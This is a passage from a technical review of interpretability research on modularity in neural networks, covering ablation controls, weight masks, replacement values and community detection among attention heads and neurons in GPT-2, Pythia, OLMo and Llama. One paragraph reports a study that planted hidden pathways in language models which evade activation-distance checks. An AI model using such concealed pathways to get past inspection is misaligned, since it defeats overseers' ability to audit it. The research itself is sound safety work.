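A cluster can be important because its neurons work together, or because it contains one neuron the network needs. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried between 53 and 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. Removing a large cluster that contained those neurons would do great damage even if the rest of the cluster contributed nothing. Removing each neuron separately, and then removing the whole cluster except the neuron whose loss did the most damage, would help distinguish the two cases.

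Connection strength is another possible explanation. The random groups match a piece in size and layer, but not in how strongly its neurons connect to the rest of the network. Suppose the algorithm puts a layer's strongly connected neurons in one cluster and its nearly idle ones in another. The first group would rank near the top for damage and the second near the bottom, even if every strong neuron contributed to every part of the task. Ranks at both extremes also produce a high Fisher statistic with a low effect measure.

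*Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded...* (2026) removed the most connected 7.5 percent of excitatory neurons from a simulated spiking network and compared the result with removing equally many random neurons and, separately, equally many random connections. Removing the hubs impaired signalling more than either control. A similar test for clusters could compare removing a cluster with removing random groups that have the same total connection strength. If removing the cluster still did more damage, its importance would be harder to attribute to a few hubs.

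### Damage that other units hide

The measured importance of a cluster can also be too low. If two clusters can do the same job, removing either one alone may not hurt the network's performance, and the test will then show neither as important.

In the best-studied example, GPT-2 small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing these heads lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Neurons can be redundant in the same way. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026)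 describes six neurons that together influence which word follows "an". Removing any one of them does almost nothing, but removing several starts to disrupt the prediction.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that later layers in language models compensate for missing ones, even when the models were trained without dropout. Dropout encourages networks to store information redundantly, which would make such compensation more likely.

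Researchers disagree about how a network compensates for a removed group. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating units were already active and counteracting the signal, and that they stop counteracting it when it is removed. When these researchers gradually varied the signal's strength, 68 of the 81 downstream units and directions they tested responded roughly in proportion, with no sudden switch. Their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task. Under either account, the accuracy lost measures how well the rest of the network performs without the group, which can differ greatly from what the group normally contributes.

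Removing units in combination can reveal roles that single removals miss. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that had evolved to play Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 hardly changed the score, yet removing only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. When they estimated each neuron's average contribution across many combinations of removed neurons, neuron 0 ranked first. They point out that a double dissociation has the same weakness as other single removals, because it also removes only one part at a time.

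Trying every combination of neurons is impossible in a large network, but grouping neurons into clusters leaves fewer combinations to test. A layer with 16 clusters has 65,536 combinations, and a sample of them could give a reasonable estimate.

Removing groups in pairs can also help distinguish a shared job from a chain of steps. If one group only processes another's output, removing it should add little damage once the other is gone. If their jobs overlap, removing it should then do more damage than it would alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found such overlap in GPT-2 small, where removing one MLP block lowered the score by 0.374, removing another lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The earlier *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used the same logic to look for chains. It removed pairs of important pieces from an MLP trained on clothing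 images and linked two pieces when one no longer mattered after the other was gone. Several pieces of the same cluster appeared to pass information to one another, as expected of a real module.

A cluster might also consist of near-duplicate neurons, which would make it coherent, and perhaps important, without it performing an interesting sub-task. Hod and colleagues argue that duplicates don't explain all their results, because activation clusters should be better at finding duplicates but were not reliably more important or coherent. They also compared networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates. However, their tables list identical numbers for those networks in the removal and visualization tests. At least one set must be a copying error, so this comparison is weak evidence.

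### What to put in a removed unit's place

Setting a neuron to zero doesn't always remove its information. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, and later layers treat lower values as a sign of falsehood. Zero is far below both, so zeroing the neuron strongly signals falsehood even when the statement is true. Setting it to 4, midway between the two, would remove the distinction. Ahmad and colleagues found that zeroing a neuron, replacing its value with an average, and using its value from another input all change the signal by amounts that vary between examples and that the researcher doesn't control.

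Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm from removing a component. Deletion is the loss of useful information, and "spoofing" is the harm from inserting misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that harms the model least. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average. For the median component in the task with Mary and John, this method did 33 percent as much damage as using the average and only 11 percent as much as zeroing, so most of the apparent importance under zeroing came from spoofing.

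The choice of method also changed which components looked most important, which matters for Hod and colleagues' ranks. Li and Janson compared each method with one that substitutes values from a similar prompt with different names. The order of components under this substitution had a correlation of 0.91 with the order from Li and Janson's own method, but only 0.59 with the order from zeroing.

The problem may be milder in the image classifiers. ReLU neurons often output zero, and Hod and colleagues zeroed the random groups too, so part of any distortion should cancel in the comparison. It won't cancel fully if a cluster's neurons are usually active together, because it is then more unusual for all of them to be zero at once than for a random group to be. Repeating the test with the best constants instead of zeros would show how much this matters.

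Averages and borrowed values stay closer to normal activity, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. They also preserve whatever is constant across the chosen inputs, which helps to isolate one task but can leak information. *FlyHack* (2026) shows this leak in a model of the fly's visual system. When the researchers replaced other connections' signals with averages for the same stimulus, sets with a median of 4.5 connections seemed enough to detect motion in 16 of 20 cases. Only 3 of those sets contained any path from the eye to the output, because the averages were supplying information about the stimulus.

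Checking whether altered activations look normal is also an unreliable safeguard. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models that stayed inactive on ordinary test prompts. Some interventions produced the expected answer through these pathways, and two common measures of distance from normal activations could not reliably identify those interventions. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found almost no sign of such false successes, so these may be rare in practice.

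Some results hold across removal methods. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, removed groups of task-related neurons from six large models. They got similar results whether they replaced the neurons' values with zeros, averages or values from altered problems. This agreement makes the results less likely to be an artefact of any one replacement.

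### From damage to a job

Even a perfect removal only shows that a cluster is needed for something. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording removed the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time and checked which video games it could still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a careless observer might have called one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carried out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game.

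The damage may also extend well beyond the task under study. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports that several circuit-finding methods chose components whose removal strongly disrupted the intended task but also damaged machinery shared with other tasks. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control for specificity. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage and effect on the output. Removing the real set revealed the known backup heads, but removing the matched sets did not. An equivalent test for clusters would check whether removing a cluster harms different abilities than removing random groups that do equal damage.

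Hod and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that importance and coherence indicate a sub-task that people would understand, and their method does not identify the sub-task or show how groups relate to one another. They recommend using it to screen for groups that deserve closer study. A later workshop version, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The removal results support the narrower claim that clustering finds more groups that are unusually important than random selection does.

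## Groups defined by function instead of connections

In the removal tests, researchers took groups from a graph and then looked for their functions. They can also start from a function, find the weights or units that serve it, and check whether these are separate from the ones that serve other functions. The groups are then relevant to the network's task by construction. But this approach needs a definition of function, and different definitions give different groups.

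### Learning which weights a sub-task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to find the weights a trained network needs for one sub-task. They chose weights over units because two sub-tasks can use the same unit but different weights into and out of it.

The method freezes the trained weights and gives each one a switch that either keeps the weight or sets it to zero. Together, the switches form a mask. Each switch starts with a 90 percent probability of being on. The algorithm repeatedly samples the switches, runs the network on examples of the sub-task, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce errors. A penalty pushes the probabilities down, so a switch should stay on only if the sub-task needs its weight. The final mask keeps the weights whose switches have a probability above one half. Switches have no intermediate settings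 because a mask that could rescale weights might create a new function instead of finding an existing one.

If the penalty is too weak, unneeded weights stay in the masks and different sub-tasks seem to share more weights than they do. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained a mask on the whole task first, raised the penalty until accuracy began to fall, and then lowered it slightly.

They measured the overlap of two masks by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Pairs of masks trained separately for the same sub-task of an image classifier had an average IoU of 93 percent, so the method gives fairly stable results. The masks do not partition the weights, since a weight can belong to several masks or to none.

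### Specialization without reuse

Csordás and colleagues looked for specialization, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function.

To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which one to perform. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each. One adder would be enough for both sums. The table gives the accuracy of MLPs after the researchers removed all the weights in one mask.

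| Weights removed | Accuracy on one sub-task | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Addition: 13% | Multiplication: 69% |
| Multiplication | Addition: 20% | Multiplication: 17% |
| First sum | First sum: 20% | Second sum: 94% |
| Second sum | First sum: 92% | Second sum: 21% |

Addition and multiplication show only half of a double dissociation. Removing the weights for addition leaves much of multiplication intact, but removing the weights for multiplication ruins both. Multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights, so removing them does more damage overall. The size difference also limits the IoU to at most 1/3.8, or 0.26, which it would reach only if multiplication used every weight that addition does. The two masks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones.

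The two sums, by contrast, give a clear double dissociation even though they are the same function. So a double dissociation is evidence that two groups work independently, but not that they do different things.

Part of this separation is automatic, because the two sums have no input or output weights in common. But when Csordás and colleagues removed only hidden-layer weights, each sum still depended mainly on its own weights. Removing the hidden-layer weights for the first sum left it at 7 percent accuracy and the second at 62 percent. To check that the method can detect sharing, they edited a network so that its hidden layers could not distinguish the two sums, and the masks overlapped almost completely in those layers.

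A test with MNIST digits gave a similar result. Each new task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order, so a network could relearn its first layer and reuse the rest. The researchers expected up to 100 percent sharing in the later layers but found less than 20 percent while the network had free capacity. Sharing rose considerably when they initialized the masks to favor weights already in use, so reuse was evidently possible even though ordinary training did not produce it.

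Their explanation is that to reuse a function, the network has to bring different inputs to the same weights in the same format and send the results to different places. Ordinary layers have no separate mechanism for this routing, so learning the function twice may be easier.

Image classifiers also had specialized weights. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, and the masks removed weights that only that class needed. They left the connections to the class's output in place so that the mask could not just disconnect that output. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small convolutional network and, in some cases, by almost 100 percent in a 110-layer ResNet, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly.

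By contrast, the graph clusters that Hod and colleagues tested rarely affected particular classes. The two results are compatible because a mask can collect weights from anywhere in the network. Weights used only to recognize airplanes may be scattered across many clusters, so a network can be specialized by class without a structural module for each class.

### Could a mask create the function it finds?

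In 2019, Hattie Zhou and colleagues showed that masks can make a network with random weights perform well above chance. A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that some will happen to do a given task. If a mask leaves a subnetwork that performs addition, the search for the mask might therefore have created that subnetwork by combining unrelated weights.

Csordás and colleagues argue that masking is less likely to create a different procedure in a trained network, because training has already tuned some of the weights to the sub-task and a mask can succeed by keeping them. They tested this by masking only about half of the layers. If masking had created a different procedure, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large MLP trained on the two sums, with its early layers masked.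 A smaller version did not have the problem. This is good evidence that the layers stay compatible, but a mask could still select one of several redundant pathways.

A more direct control is to run the same search on random networks. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Break It Down*, using a similar masking method. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it, while the fourth broke one of these conditions. They trained one mask to detect "inside" and another to detect "touching". They then tested the weights each mask selected on their own, and the network with those weights removed.

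In most cases, each masked network did better on its own condition, and the rest of the network did better on the other. The results for a small language model were similar. But three sets of results, including one for counting shapes in a ResNet-50, did not differ significantly from those of random networks. The objection therefore holds in some cases but does not explain the results as a whole, so each mask needs its own comparison with a random network.

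*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained an MLP on five rules with a penalty that favoured few weights, then silenced one weight at a time and recorded which rules' outputs changed. Keeping only the weights for one rule preserved much of the accuracy on that rule and reduced it on the others. Testing weights singly leaves less room for assembling a new function than searching through combinations of them, but it can miss weights that have backups.

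### What a unit responds to and what it affects

A mask requires the researcher to choose a sub-task in advance. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording instead measured the functional similarity of every pair of units in a layer, then clustered the units by that similarity. Their upstream measures compare how units respond to inputs, and their downstream measures compare how units affect outputs.

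| Family | Measure | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Covariance | their activations vary together across images |
| Upstream | Input sensitivity | small changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Downstream | Output sensitivity | small changes to either affect the same outputs |
| Downstream | Loss interaction | the effect of one on the loss depends on the activation of the other |

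The loss interaction is the second derivative ∂²*L*/∂*hᵢ*∂*hⱼ*, where *L* is the loss and *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are the two activations. All four measures average over the images and ignore the sign of the result. Each has a raw and a normalized version. For each of these eight versions, the researchers treated the similarities as edge strengths and searched for the division with the highest *Q*.

The two families need not agree, even in a perfectly organized network. Suppose a layer has four units, each with one input and one output connection of equal strength:

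| | Sends to output A | Sends to output B |
|---|---|---|
| Receives from left input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| Receives from right input | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |

Input sensitivity groups the units by row, as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and output sensitivity groups them by column, as {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both divisions have a *Q* of 0.5, the maximum for two groups, but no two units are grouped together in both. Four ways of splitting the weight graph into two groups tie for the lowest n-cut, 0.50. Two of them group the units by row and two by column, so the weight graph gives no basis for choosing between the divisions.

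The researchers trained 270 MLPs on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units and varying amounts of dropout, L1 penalty, or L2 penalty. They discarded 21 networks with low accuracy and compared the rest with 500 untrained ones.

Dropout raised *Q* more than either penalty did, especially for the upstream measures, although the researchers had expected it to lower *Q*. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another. The researchers suggest this redundancy may also explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made weights more clusterable. If so, some of that increase came from duplicated units rather than a better division of labour.

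They had also expected the eight measures to give broadly similar groups. Measures within a family usually agreed well, but upstream and downstream groups had little in common, and training made them only slightly more similar. The agreement among downstream measures was mostly present before training, so it does not show that the network had learned to divide its work. The agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training, and mainly in networks with strong regularization.

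This evidence comes from small networks on a task that may have no natural division into parts. The chance term in *Q* was designed for graphs of connections, and Lange and colleagues question whether it suits similarities between units. But an unsuitable chance term would affect all eight measures, so it does not easily explain why they fall into two sets.

The phrase "the functional modules of a network" is therefore ambiguous until function is defined. Units that detect the same strokes may contribute to different digits, so grouping units by what they detect may produce different modules than grouping them by what they contribute to. This could also explain why Hod and colleagues' clusters did better on the visualization score, an upstream test, than on the class range, a downstream one.

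### Circuits for tasks that build on each other

The best place to look for reused parts in a network is a set of tasks that contain one another. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing strings of symbols. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, and "repeat" returns the whole string twice. "Reverse" puts the symbols in the opposite order, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. The other four combine two strings or delete one of them.

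For each task, the researchers learned a mask over the outputs of individual units and replaced the output of every excluded unit with its average on that task. The remaining units formed the circuit. Circuits ranged from 13 percent of all units for copy to 39 percent for "prepend", which puts the second string before the first. The method recovered every neuron in the known circuits of four small test transformers.

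Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, and the two tasks that join strings had the highest value, 0.46. These values are above chance. For example, random circuits the size of copy and reverse would have an IoU of about 0.08, compared with the actual 0.34. But the circuits concentrate in certain components, which would raise the overlap even if their units were random within those components. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that circuits that recall facts in GPT-2 Large also overlapped much more than random sets of equal size. A stricter test would use random sets with the same number of units in each component as the real circuits.

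Overlap between circuits is also a poor guide to shared function. Every other circuit is larger than the copy circuit, so one can measure how much of the copy circuit each contains and how well each one copies.

| Circuit | Share of copy circuit included | Accuracy on copy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 42% | 90% |
| Echo | 56% | 83% |
| Swap | 54% | 65% |
| Shift | 55% | 16% |
| Reverse | 57% | 0% |

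The repeat circuit copies well without most of the copy circuit, while the reverse circuit includes more of the copy circuit but never succeeds. The replacement values may explain some of the failures, because excluded units keep their average values from the original task even when the circuit is tested on a new one. But the repeat circuit's success shows that the copy circuit is not the only set of units in the model that can copy.

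Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every unit that belonged to either one. On echo, the repeat and reverse circuits had accuracies of 6 and 0 percent separately, and 78 percent when merged. On shift, the swap and reverse circuits had accuracies of 7 and 0 percent separately, and 33 percent when merged. The researchers see these gains as a sign of some modularity.

Merging circuits also lowered accuracy on reverse, from 96 percent to 10 percent when its circuit was merged with the repeat circuit and to 45 percent when it was merged with the swap circuit. A self-contained module should keep working when another is added. The complete model performs echo almost perfectly, so restoring enough units of any kind might also bring back some of that ability. Merging each circuit with an equally large random set of units would show how much the particular combination matters.

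The circuits also depend on the replacement values. For each task, the circuit found using zeros and the one found using averages had an IoU of only 0.19 to 0.54. The lowest value was for copy, and it was about half the IoU between the copy and echo circuits when both were found using averages. Repeating the search with different random seeds gave the same circuit, so the disagreement comes from the method, not noise.

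### Whole components or single neurons

A part shared by two tasks may carry out an operation they have in common, or it may be needed for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to separate these cases using six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each example, they ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10 percent. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10 percent for at least half of its examples.

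When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits for different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Overlap at this level is therefore weak evidence about whether two tasks share a procedure.

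When the parts were individual MLP neurons, the circuits of most tasks barely overlapped, and removing a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons also varied greatly between examples. A task's circuit covered a median of only 4 percent of the neurons listed for an example, compared with 89 percent when the parts were whole components. Language models therefore look specialized at the scale of neurons but almost undivided at the scale of whole components.

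The component circuits also depended on the ranking method. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an IoU of 0.23. One of those methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped more than twice as much.

Selecting components by a more specific role can give a different result. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines "lexical task heads", attention heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. On average, 73 percent of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. The results probably differ because ranking components by their overall effect also picks up those that every task needs, which selection by role leaves out.

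## Communities of heads and neurons in language models

Wang divided the attention heads of GPT-2 small into communities using only the model's weights, whereas a search for a circuit starts from a chosen task. The coupling coefficient introduced earlier measures how well the directions one head writes to in the residual stream match the directions a later head reads from. Before clustering the heads, Wang had to decide which couplings were strong enough to count as edges.

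### How much coupling chance would produce

The chance level of *C*² given earlier is 1/768 for GPT-2 small because the squared cosines of the angles between any direction and 768 perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random rotation of the first head's directions favours no axis, so if one axis is a direction that the second head reads, the squared cosine with it averages 1/768. *C*² is a weighted average of these squared cosines, so it also averages 1/768, whatever the strengths of the directions.

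The strengths do affect how much *C*² varies from one rotation to the next. Wang calculated this spread exactly and expressed each coupling as a number of standard deviations above or below chance. In an untrained model of GPT-2's shape, about 2 percent of couplings are more than two standard deviations above chance and about 2 percent are more than two below. In the trained model, 47 percent are above that range and 42 percent are below it, averaged over queries, keys and values. Training evidently makes many pairs of heads more aligned than chance and many others less aligned. In Pythia-160m, a small open model with published training snapshots, the above-chance alignment appeared first. After 1,000 training steps, 61 percent of key couplings were well above chance and none were well below. By step 4,000, 17 percent were well below.

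This many couplings exceed chance partly because the chance baseline assumes unrelated directions, while the components of any trained model share much of the residual stream's structure. The chance spread is also narrow, because each head uses up to 64 directions and their random overlaps largely average out. A modest alignment can therefore be many standard deviations from chance, much as small differences in n-cut were highly significant for the image classifiers.

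Wang's stricter rule for edges therefore scores each coupling against its own class, the couplings of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart:

*z* = (*C* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the couplings in the class from their median. For a bell-shaped distribution, the denominator equals the standard deviation, but a few extreme couplings hardly change it. A standard correction for multiple tests sets the cut-off so that at most 5 percent of the selected edges should be ordinary members of their class. In practice, an edge needs a *z* of about 3 to be selected. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead removes 61 percent of the 1,051 edges, because the strongest couplings inflate the spread.

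### Five communities in GPT-2 small

For clustering, Wang linked two heads if at least one of their three couplings passed, and set the link's strength to the number that passed. Of the 144 heads, 133 form one connected graph with 717 links. The Louvain algorithm divided this graph into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the communities are not just groups of neighbouring layers.

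The division has a *Q* of 0.283. If the communities had equal volumes, about 52 percent of each community's link strength would go to other communities. An approximate formula from Guimerà and colleagues gives a *Q* of about 0.27 for the best division of a purely random graph with the same number of nodes and links. Wang does not compare the score with scores for randomized graphs, and the score alone is almost no evidence of real communities.

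The agreement between runs is more encouraging. Wang ran Louvain with ten random seeds and compared the first division with the other nine using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how well two divisions agree on which pairs of heads belong in the same community. It is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.84 and the lowest value was 0.67, so most of the structure is stable but some heads change communities.

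In every run, all five of the model's main induction heads were in the same community. If heads were assigned at random to communities of these sizes, that would happen only about once in 440 tries. The five may be grouped together because they share a link that induction relies on. In the weights, one head in an earlier layer, which attends to the previous token, has the strongest key coupling into all five.

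### Removing the induction community

Wang then tested whether the community of 30 heads that contains the induction heads is responsible for copying. Each prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The average loss was 12.61 on the first block, because random tokens are unpredictable, and 0.21 on the copy, because the model could look up what came next. The difference between the two losses measures in-context copying.

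Wang replaced the output of each head in the community with that head's average output, which removed 94.7 percent of the difference. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 percent and at most 4.9 percent. The loss on the first block hardly changed, so the model had stopped copying but had not broken down in general. On ordinary text, the loss rose by 0.51.

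Removing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8 percent. Removing the community's other 25 heads destroyed 72.9 percent, compared with a median of 2.8 percent for matched random sets. The community therefore contains much more of the copying machinery than the five heads that stand out individually. Removing only the previous-token head from those 25 destroyed 1.9 percent, and removing only the other 24 destroyed 13.5 percent. One of the five random sets matched to those 24 did more damage. These heads seem to matter mainly when the heads that can compensate for them are also missing.

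This is strong evidence that one community matters for one ability, but not that the five communities each have a different function. Wang tested only this community and chose it because its function was already known. Removing each of the other four and measuring copying would show whether copying depends specifically on this community. A double dissociation would also require an ability that depends on another community and remains when this one is removed.

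Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. The table gives the share of copying that each removal destroyed. The controls for GPT-2 small are new random draws, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
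| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The replication is clearest in GPT-2 medium, where removing the five induction heads has almost no effect but removing the community stops nearly all copying. GPT-Neo provides no useful evidence, since removing random heads is almost as harmful as removing the community. In GPT-2 large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, a sign of severe general damage.

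The community in Pythia-2.8B contains 43 percent of the model's heads. Many layers had too few other heads for a matched control, so half of the heads in the layer-matched sets came from the community itself. This overlap explains the 90.5 percent figure for those sets. A community this large is also hardly a separate part of the model. The results are most convincing in the two smaller GPT-2 models, and it is unclear whether the method can find communities small enough to be useful in large models.

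Wang found that a few pairs of neurons with strong connections in the weights also have correlated activations, but did not divide the neurons into communities. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs have a coupling of at least 0.5, while chance would produce almost none above 0.23. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

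### Heads that focus on the same inputs

Three other groups built their graphs by running models on data. Xu (2026) clustered heads in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. Igor Shilov and colleagues clustered neurons in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) clustered whole weight matrices in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*.

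| | Nodes | What makes an edge strong | Graph uses | Algorithm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Heads | Matching directions in the stream | Weights | Louvain | Random heads |
| Xu | Heads | Focusing on the same inputs | Data | Spectral clustering | Random heads |
| Shilov and colleagues | MLP neurons | Influencing the same predictions | Data | Leiden | Communities with shuffled members |
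| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Importance for the same skills | Weights and data | Louvain, 100 runs combined | Similar matrices from nearby layers |

For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any one token. A head counted as "focused" on the half of the texts where this share was highest. Xu then predicted whether each head was focused from the states of all the others. The strength of an edge reflects how much one head helps predict another once the rest are taken into account. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so two heads that are never focused on the same text can also end up in one group.

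Xu used spectral clustering to divide the heads into between 4 and 12 groups. Xu then used existing labels for the heads, such as "previous-token head", to choose the number of groups and then one group to test. The clustering itself does not use these labels, but choosing the group this way favours heads that researchers already know how to describe. Xu set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and compared the damage with the damage from removing five random sets of the same size.

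In two ordinary language models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, the chosen groups passed the test on both artificial repeated sequences and natural text. The clearest result came from ten heads in the first two layers of OLMo. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of natural text from 27.8 to 10.4 percent. Xu reports that this drop was about 50 standard deviations larger than the effect of removing the random sets.

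That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence. It depends on a standard deviation estimated from only five random sets, and a group chosen at random would have a one in six chance of doing more damage than all five. Xu's standard procedure also draws the random heads from anywhere in the model, while the groups for natural text are all in the first four layers, so the groups may do more damage because early heads matter more. For the artificial sequences, Xu took the random heads from the same layers as the group, and the difference in loss was only about two standard deviations.

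The method failed on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. Clusters from natural text were unrelated to the known types of head. Xu then divided the texts into four sets according to the router's choices, and in one set the clusters matched the head types better than in random divisions of the texts. But removing the best group of 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on that set and by 1.25 on the other texts. Removing heads at random also lowered the loss, though by much less.

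Xu treats this as a clear failure because removing a useful group should raise the loss. The result is a little more mixed, since removing the group lowered the model's score for the correct token on the set where Xu had found it, which counts as damage under Xu's own criteria. Even so, the model did not need this statistically reliable cluster for good predictions.

The clusters also depend heavily on the text. In the same model, groups found with artificial sequences and groups found with natural text had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.00 to 0.15. Wang's communities were much more stable, but that comparison changed only the random seed. The two studies used different models, so it is unknown whether heads that are closely coupled in the weights also tend to focus together.

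### Neurons that influence the same predictions

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons with a shared effect, not just shared activity. They ran the language model Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. They estimated each MLP neuron's influence on the most likely next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which that token's log probability changes with the activation. For each prompt, they kept the five most influential neurons in each layer.

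Two neurons get an edge if they appear on these lists together far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Without this correction, neurons that influence many predictions would all seem connected. The researchers then grouped the neurons using Leiden, a refinement of the Louvain algorithm, and replaced *Q* with a score whose resolution can be adjusted. They pooled the groups from six resolutions and kept those with at most 128 neurons. A neuron can therefore belong to several groups, but only one at each resolution.

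A community "explains" a new prompt if it passes three tests in at least one of its layers:

- Setting the community's neurons to zero changes the model's prediction substantially.
- Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero also changes it substantially.
- Setting all of them to zero except the community's changes it very little.

In the last two tests, the researchers also left on any of 17 neurons that are influential for a large share of all prompts. The second test is necessary because some layers hardly matter for a given prompt, so any group in such a layer would seem sufficient.

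The communities explained 10.3 percent of the new prompts in at least one layer, 8.7 percent in at least four layers and 3.3 percent in at least twelve. Thousands of communities and various combinations of layers gave each prompt many chances to pass, so some successes must be luck. In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved the communities' sizes and layers. The shuffled communities explained 2.9 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real ones.

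The same experiment also compared ways of choosing the influential neurons. Communities built from activation strength alone explained only 2.5 to 2.7 percent of prompts, no more than the shuffled communities did. Like the result from OLMoE, this suggests that being active at the same time is weak evidence that components work together.

The groups that pass can be small. To test the prediction of the word after "an", Shilov and colleagues kept the six neurons mentioned earlier and four of the generally influential ones, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the same six layers. The prediction usually stayed almost the same. The six neurons can partly substitute for one another, since one of them restores most of the effect by itself, but the other five can also work without it. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one particular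 neuron ruins the prediction.

Most of the communities have narrow functions. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by function and classified 42 percent as handling common phrases, such as "each other". Another 20 percent mainly raise or lower the probability of one particular word. Only 3 percent deal with grammar, but these account for 15 percent of the explained prompts because grammatical choices come up often. Communities for retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, account for another 3 percent of the prompts.

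"Explained" also has a limited meaning here, because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working during the tests. A community therefore accounts for what certain MLP layers contribute, not for the whole prediction. The researchers intervened only at the last token of each prompt, so they could not find groups that work across several tokens. The remaining 90 percent of prompts may involve such groups, groups that the clustering split up, or no small groups at all.

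### Weight matrices that matter for the same skills

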